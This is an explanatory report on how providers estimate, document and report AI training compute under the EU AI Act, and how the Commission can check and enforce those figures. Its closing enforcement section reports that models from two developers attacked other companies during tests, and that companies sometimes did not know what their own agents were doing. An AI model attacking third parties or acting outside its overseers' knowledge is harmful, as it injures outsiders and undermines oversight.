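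Annex XI doesn't specify how precise the figures must be. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that providers can sign to help demonstrate compliance, is more specific. Signatories commit to documenting all the information listed in its *Model Documentation Form*, although they may use their own format. They also commit to keeping each old version of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market.

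The Form has separate columns for the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI in each member state, and downstream providers (companies that build the model into their own AI systems). These are the fields for figures that bear on training compute:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | The period measured, with calendar days and "hardware days" for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure | The period measured, with a range such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
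| Amount of computation | FLOP, to at least two significant figures | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 | Nothing |
| Total parameters | To at least two significant figures | A range, such as 50–100 billion | The same range |
| Size of the training data | To at least two significant figures | To at least one significant figure | Nothing |

The provider also uses a separate methodology field to tell the AI Office how it measured or estimated the computation. Providers hand over the columns meant for the AI Office and national authorities only on request, and national authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Recipients must keep the information confidential.

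An order of magnitude gives a national authority very little information about a model near the threshold. The Form doesn't specify whether 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP should be reported as 10^24, by keeping the exponent, or as 10^25, by rounding to the nearest power of ten. One significant figure for hardware days is also imprecise, since 3 × 10^5 could mean anything from 250,000 to almost 350,000 days.

The Form is also unclear about which of the guidelines' two definitions of training compute it uses. For the earlier example of a 5-billion-parameter model trained partly on generated text, the provider could reasonably enter either 9.0 × 10^22 or 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider should say in the methodology field which definition it used.

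Companies that want to modify a model need the original's training compute for the one-third test. As the last column shows, the Form gives them neither that figure nor the number of training tokens from which they could estimate it. Under the Code, downstream providers can request more information and should normally get an answer within 14 days. But the information must be necessary for them to understand the model well enough to integrate it and to comply with their own obligations under the Act. Knowing the training compute helps them comply, but a reluctant provider could object that it doesn't help them integrate the model.

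#### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation, for authorities or for downstream providers, if they meet the European Commission's conditions. The licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the model must not be monetised. Providers must also publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

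The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so a provider that relies on it needs some estimate of the model's cumulative training compute. A rough estimate is enough for Apertus, at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, because even a figure 30% higher would be below the threshold. For an open model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a careful record of the estimate is worth keeping even though the provider is exempt from the technical documentation, because a small underestimate could mean that the model is actually over the threshold and the exemption doesn't apply.

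#### A common method under Article 53(5)

Article 53(5) lets the Commission adopt a delegated act on how to measure and calculate the figures in the technical documentation, so that they are comparable and verifiable. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have committed signatories to reporting their compute and energy figures in line with any such act. Under the final Form, they are to describe their own methodology "in the absence of a delegated act".

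The Commission had therefore not used this power when it published the Code in July 2025. No confirmed report of a delegated act had appeared by December 2026, but a provider should check the EU's Official Journal before choosing its own method.

Unlike the guidelines, a delegated act would bind providers. It could, for example, specify how to count the compute for running a teacher model, or require providers to measure utilisation instead of assuming a value. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses the need for standardised methodologies, and the two totals for Qwen3-0.6B and Model C suggest that they are needed. But training methods change quickly, and a delegated act is harder to revise than guidelines.

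### What Erben and colleagues would add

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues recommended a longer and more concrete list of things to record than the Commission adopted:

| Item | The Commission's rules on records and notifications | Model Documentation Form |
|---|---|---|
| Chips allocated to each phase | Not listed | Only total hardware days for each type of chip |
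| Measured utilisation | Not listed | No field |
| Duration | Not listed | Calendar days |
| Number of parameters | Not listed | Total parameters |
| Number of active parameters | Not listed | No field |

The gap is smaller in practice than it looks in the middle column. A provider can't properly describe a hardware-based estimate without giving the formula's inputs, including utilisation. But a provider using an architecture-based estimate could comply with a literal reading of the rules by writing that it multiplied the number of parameters by the number of tokens by six, without giving either number.

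Of the fields missing from the Form, the one for active parameters is the most likely to cause confusion. For DeepSeek-V3, the Form would show 6.7 × 10^11 total parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. An official who put these into the shortcut would get an estimate 18 times too high, and might suspect the provider of hiding most of its compute. The provider could prevent this by adding a line to the methodology field that gives the number of active parameters.

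Without utilisation, which varies so much between runs, hardware days are a weak check on the reported total.

### A record for an invented run

A useful record can be short. The one below is for an invented provider that plans to train a dense model with 90 billion parameters:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 1 March 2027, two months before pre-training |
| Quantity | Cumulative training compute; a multiplication and an addition count as two operations |
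| Method | Architecture-based: 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each generated token, plus attention in pre-training |
| Pre-training | 16.5 trillion tokens: 8.91 × 10^24 FLOP, plus 6.7% for attention (texts of 8,192 tokens, width 10,240), makes 9.50 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | The model generates 1 trillion tokens and trains on each once: 0.72 × 10^24 |
| Bought text | 200 billion tokens; assumes that the seller's model has 100 billion active parameters and that the seller kept half its output: 0.08 × 10^24 |
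| Left out | Evaluations and small experimental runs |
| Estimate | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Uncertainties | Pre-training, 5% either way; reinforcement learning, 0.5 to 2 trillion tokens; seller kept between a tenth and all of its output |
| Range | 9.4 × 10^24 to 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP if all errors run in the same direction |
| Cross-check | Pre-training plan of 6.7 million H100-hours, at the 40% utilisation measured on an earlier run: 9.5 × 10^24 |
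| Conclusion | Accurate to within 15%; notify by 15 March 2027 |

Reinforcement learning makes up only 7% of the estimate but could contribute the largest error. If the model generates 2 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion, the total rises by 0.72 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a 5% overrun in pre-training would add. The provider therefore has reason to track the number of generated tokens during training.

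The notification would contain much less. The provider would send the Commission a figure of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, preferably with the unrounded 1.03 × 10^25, and a summary of the method. The provider could leave out the range, even though its lower end is below the threshold.

After training, the provider should replace the planned figures with actual ones and keep the old version. The technical documentation has to be ready when the model goes on the market, so its figures can differ from those in the notification even if both were correct when written.

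### What developers have published

The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation but doesn't require it. The most detailed public examples come from developers of open models, who may not have to keep such documentation.

The developers of Apertus spread the information over several documents. The model card for the 70-billion-parameter version, Swiss AI's *Apertus-70B-2509*, gives 15 trillion training tokens, a 16-bit number format and 4,096 GH200 chips, but no FLOP figure or running time. The technical report, *Apertus*, gives the total of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Together, the two documents cover most of what the AI Office's column of the Form requires on compute.

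That column also calls for a description of the period measured, because a figure such as training time can include or exclude overheads. The GPU-hours in the report come to 250,000 hardware days without overheads and about 370,000 with them. If a provider entered either number without explanation, the AI Office would have to guess the provider's utilisation.

Apertus also needed an update within about a year. Xu and colleagues describe how the developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens to make version 1.5, which can also take in images and audio. The shortcut gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for the extra pre-training, which brings the total to about 7.6 × 10^24 before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines this is still the same model, so the record for version 1.5 must include the earlier compute, which makes up almost nine tenths of that total.

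Ciarfaglia and colleagues' record for the Italian model EngGPT2 comes closest to the list from Erben and colleagues. It gives the number of active parameters, and the GPU-hours and measured utilisation for each of four phases, so a reader can repeat the calculation and compare it with the shortcut. They published this for a model below even the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose AI models.

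## Can the Commission check an estimate, and what follows if it is wrong?

The AI Office can repeat the calculation in a provider's record, but the inputs come from the provider. If the provider understates its training tokens or its utilisation, the estimate will be too low even though the arithmetic is correct. The AI Office needs other evidence to find such an error.

Erben and colleagues describe several ways to get it. Three are at least partly available today:

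| Check | Data it needs | Error it could reveal | Could it detect a 30% error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates by different methods | Parameters, tokens, chip-hours, utilisation and perhaps energy use | A gap of more than ten times, or a smaller one if the inputs are well documented | Perhaps, if the mistake is honest |
| Asking cloud companies | Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Missing chip-hours | Only if the error is in the chip-hours |
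| Protecting whistleblowers | An employee who knows the real figure, preferably with documents | An error of any size | Yes, if somebody comes forward |

The tenfold figure is from Erben and colleagues. The rest of the last two columns is an inference from how each check works.

### Comparing one estimate with another

If a provider's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, Erben and colleagues would treat this as evidence that it is breaking the rules. This threshold is high enough that the two estimates for Model H, which differ by a factor of 9.9, would fall just below it. But it can't be very low, because honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two.

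The AI Office can look for smaller errors if it has the inputs to an estimate as well as the result. For example, if a provider forgot to count a phase of reinforcement learning that took a quarter of its chip time, its chip-hours would look too high for the number of tokens it reported, and an official could ask what else the chips were used for.

A dishonest provider can make the two estimates agree by misreporting the inputs to both. Suppose it trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 21.4 trillion tokens, using 9 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Both methods give 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP. If the provider reports 16 trillion tokens and 30% utilisation, both give 9.6 × 10^24. The true value is a third above the reported one, but the estimates match and every input looks normal. The provider could also claim 20% utilisation, which is still in the typical range, and halve its reported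 compute. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates can't detect fraud, because the provider supplies all the information.

They suggest making a third estimate from the energy used in training. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), equates 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, or about a kilowatt per chip. At that rate, the run in the example would use about 9 gigawatt-hours. An electricity bill could therefore reveal that a provider had left out a large share of its chip-hours. It would be much less useful if the provider had reported the right hours but the wrong utilisation.

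### Asking the companies that rent out chips

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record the type of chip and the hours of use for billing. Erben and colleagues propose comparing these records with the provider's figures. Unlike the first check, this one doesn't rely on the provider's word.

The records are good evidence of chip-hours. If the provider in the example had reported 6.75 million hours instead of 9 million, its cloud bill would have exposed the error. But the bill doesn't show how many useful operations the chips performed. At 20% to 60% utilisation, 9 million H100-hours could mean 6.4 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The cloud company may also have data on the traffic between chips, which allows a more precise estimate. Even so, Erben and colleagues say the result is only an upper bound, because the customer may have used the chips for other work too.

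An upper bound on compute can still show that a provider is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. At 60% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, reaching the threshold takes about 4.7 million H100-hours. A provider that can show it rented only 3 million H100-hours and used no other chips is almost certainly below it.

Requiring cloud companies to hand over this information would be difficult. Erben and colleagues point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and that a provider could split its training among several cloud companies. Some providers also belong to the same company as their cloud supplier. Erben and colleagues instead suggest encouraging providers to ask their suppliers for the records and submit them voluntarily. This would suit an honest provider near the threshold, which has the most to gain from outside evidence.

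### Protecting whistleblowers

An engineer who has seen the training logs may know that the provider reported 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP when its internal figure was 1.28 × 10^25. Such evidence can reveal a 30% error as easily as a tenfold one.

It can also show what the provider believed, which chip records and electricity bills cannot. This matters because the accuracy rule depends on the provider's "best judgement". An internal message that says "we're over, but let's report 9.6" would show that the provider didn't believe its own figure.

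Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether the directive is enough for employees of AI developers and cloud companies. Whistleblowing can't serve as a routine check, because somebody inside the company has to know about the error and be willing to report it.

### Research on stronger checks

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, US and UK all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical means of verifying them. Ansari reviews 20 possible mechanisms and rates cloud billing records as usable now. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Recognising a training run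 is also much easier than measuring its compute to within 30%.

Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. Ansari notes that H100s already contain counters that track FLOP, but these were designed for debugging, and a user may be able to tamper with them. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even a perfect meter would count testing and other work that the Commission leaves out.

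Another approach is to check the training itself. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals for cryptographic proofs of training and for rerunning parts of a declared run. In a rerun, an inspector repeats some of the training from a saved version of the model and checks whether the result matches the next saved version. In principle, this could catch a provider that trained on 21.4 trillion tokens and declared 16 trillion. It would help less with synthetic data that the provider generated and then discarded, because generating that data leaves no trace in the model's parameters. These proposals come from research on international treaties, and the AI Act doesn't require any of them.

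Finding a training run that a provider hasn't declared is a separate problem. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts. But about 3,700 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform 10^25 FLOP in 80 days using less than 4 megawatts. A provider can therefore train a model just above the systemic-risk threshold in a data centre too small for satellites to detect reliably.

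### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require answers from providers. The current text on the European Commission's page *Article 91* lets it request the technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act. This includes a record of a compute estimate, even though the Commission only "expects" providers to keep one. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines.

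Article 91 covers only the model's provider, so the Commission can't use it to demand records from a cloud company. But the Commission can ask the provider for its cloud bills, and a provider that alters those takes a greater risk than one that chooses a convenient utilisation figure.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to request access to the model, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission may ask for the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and as much access as the provider's own employees have. This regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings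 Implementing Act*.

These powers exist mainly for testing what a model can do, and they would settle only part of a dispute about compute. An expert with the parameters and the code can count the total and active parameters and work out the operations per token. But the expert can't tell from the finished model how many tokens the provider trained it on, and the machines that host it may not be the ones that trained it. Test scores are too unreliable a guide to the missing figures, so the number of tokens and the chip-hours would still have to come from the provider's records.

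### Fines, and incorrect information

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is the higher of the two only when turnover exceeds €500 million. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €20 million. Any fine has to be proportionate.

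The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted "intentionally or negligently". It must then have done one of four things:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act
- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information"
- failed to comply with a measure the Commission requested, such as a recall of the model
- failed to give access for an evaluation

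It isn't entirely clear whether the words about incorrect information apply only to answers to requests under Article 91 or also to a figure in a notification. The first reading is more natural, because the words come straight after the reference to those requests. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article also uses the phrase "requested information". A provider that deliberately put a false figure in its notification would probably still be liable under the first item, for infringing Article 52(1).

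Similarly, neither the Act nor the guidelines says whether the 30% margin applies when a provider answers a request from the AI Office for a model's training compute. If the provider answers "9.5 × 10^24 FLOP" and the true figure is 1.15 × 10^25, the answer is incorrect. The provider can largely avoid this problem by calling the figure an estimate and giving its range and assumptions, since that statement can be true even if the figure is wrong.

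Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages, with evidence in annexes. The provider can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Three wrong estimates

Suppose that in each of these cases a model's training took more than 10^25 FLOP and its provider didn't notify the Commission.

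#### An honest estimate within the margin

The provider from the earlier example estimated 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later found that training had taken 1.15 × 10^25. If the margin only excuses an honest mistake in the estimate, the model has been in the systemic-risk class since its training compute passed the threshold.

A fine for the period before the discovery seems unlikely. The provider didn't act intentionally, and a dated record of careful work would make it hard to call the provider negligent. But the guidelines don't say that an estimate within the margin rules out negligence. A provider might have guessed its utilisation without basis and come within the 30% margin by luck.

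They also don't explain what happens to the duties the provider missed. It should have been evaluating the model and tracking serious incidents all along, and it can't do that retroactively. The Commission might ask only for compliance from now on, or it might want a review of past incidents. But if the provider learns the true figure and lets the two-week deadline pass, its failure to notify is clearly no longer an honest mistake.

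#### An estimate outside the margin

Suppose the provider had estimated 7 × 10^24 FLOP for the same model, so the true value is 64% higher than the estimate. Missing the margin isn't itself a ground for a fine, because the margin appears only in the non-binding guidelines. But the provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, so the Commission would have to decide whether that was negligent.

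Whether a provider was negligent depends on why its estimate was wrong. A provider has little excuse if it assumed 30% utilisation when its own measurements showed 49%, and a much better one if it relied on false information from a data seller. A large error is harder to explain than a small one, but the guidelines don't set an error size above which the Commission will presume negligence.

An error matters much less if the true figure is below the threshold. A provider that estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure is 6 × 10^24 is also outside the margin, but it has no duty to notify. Its technical documentation is still wrong, but the Act sets no standard of accuracy for that number, so it is unclear whether the Commission could treat the error as an infringement.

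#### A failure to notify

In the third case, the provider estimates 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and tells nobody. The European Commission states in its guidelines that it can designate the model as one with systemic risk, that the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and that the provider may be fined. The Commission could also find separate infringements if the provider neglected the evaluations, incident reports and security that the Act requires for such models.

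The provider may also have lost its best chance to contest the classification, because the Act lets providers submit their arguments with the notification. A provider whose model the Commission designates for its capabilities can ask for a reassessment after six months. The guidelines don't offer this when the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify. Such a provider could perhaps notify late and include its arguments, but the guidelines don't say whether the Commission would consider them.

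Under its implementing regulation, the Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start only when it ends. The regulation doesn't specify whether a failure to notify is continuing conduct, though that seems the obvious reading. A request for information restarts the five years, up to a total of ten.

In any of these cases, the Commission may consider a provider's commitments under the Code of Practice when it sets a fine. It also plans to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and says that providers that have not signed may receive more requests for information. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the Commission's help site for the Act.

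### Enforcement since August 2026

Mondaq divides the AI Office's first requests, from late August, into two sets. One covered safety and security, including external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, and also covered how they complied with copyright law.

Mätzler reports that the first requests were headed "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's rules on AI systems, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request. Article 91, which covers general-purpose models, doesn't distinguish between simple and other requests. It says the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Mondaq calls the requests legally binding.

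The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the AI Office was still analysing the answers to the first requests and that formal investigations were possible.

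On 16 November, the AI Office also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). No fine or designation under Chapter V was publicly known by December 2026.

Training compute does not appear in any published description of these requests. This is unsurprising for the largest developers, whose models are far above the threshold, and it is little evidence of how the AI Office would treat a provider whose estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

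The questions about incidents show how much the AI Office depends on what companies tell it. Virkkunen said that the Office had learnt of some incidents from the press, although providers have to report serious ones, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Journalists are much less likely to notice that a provider's compute estimate is 30% too low than to notice an attack on another company.
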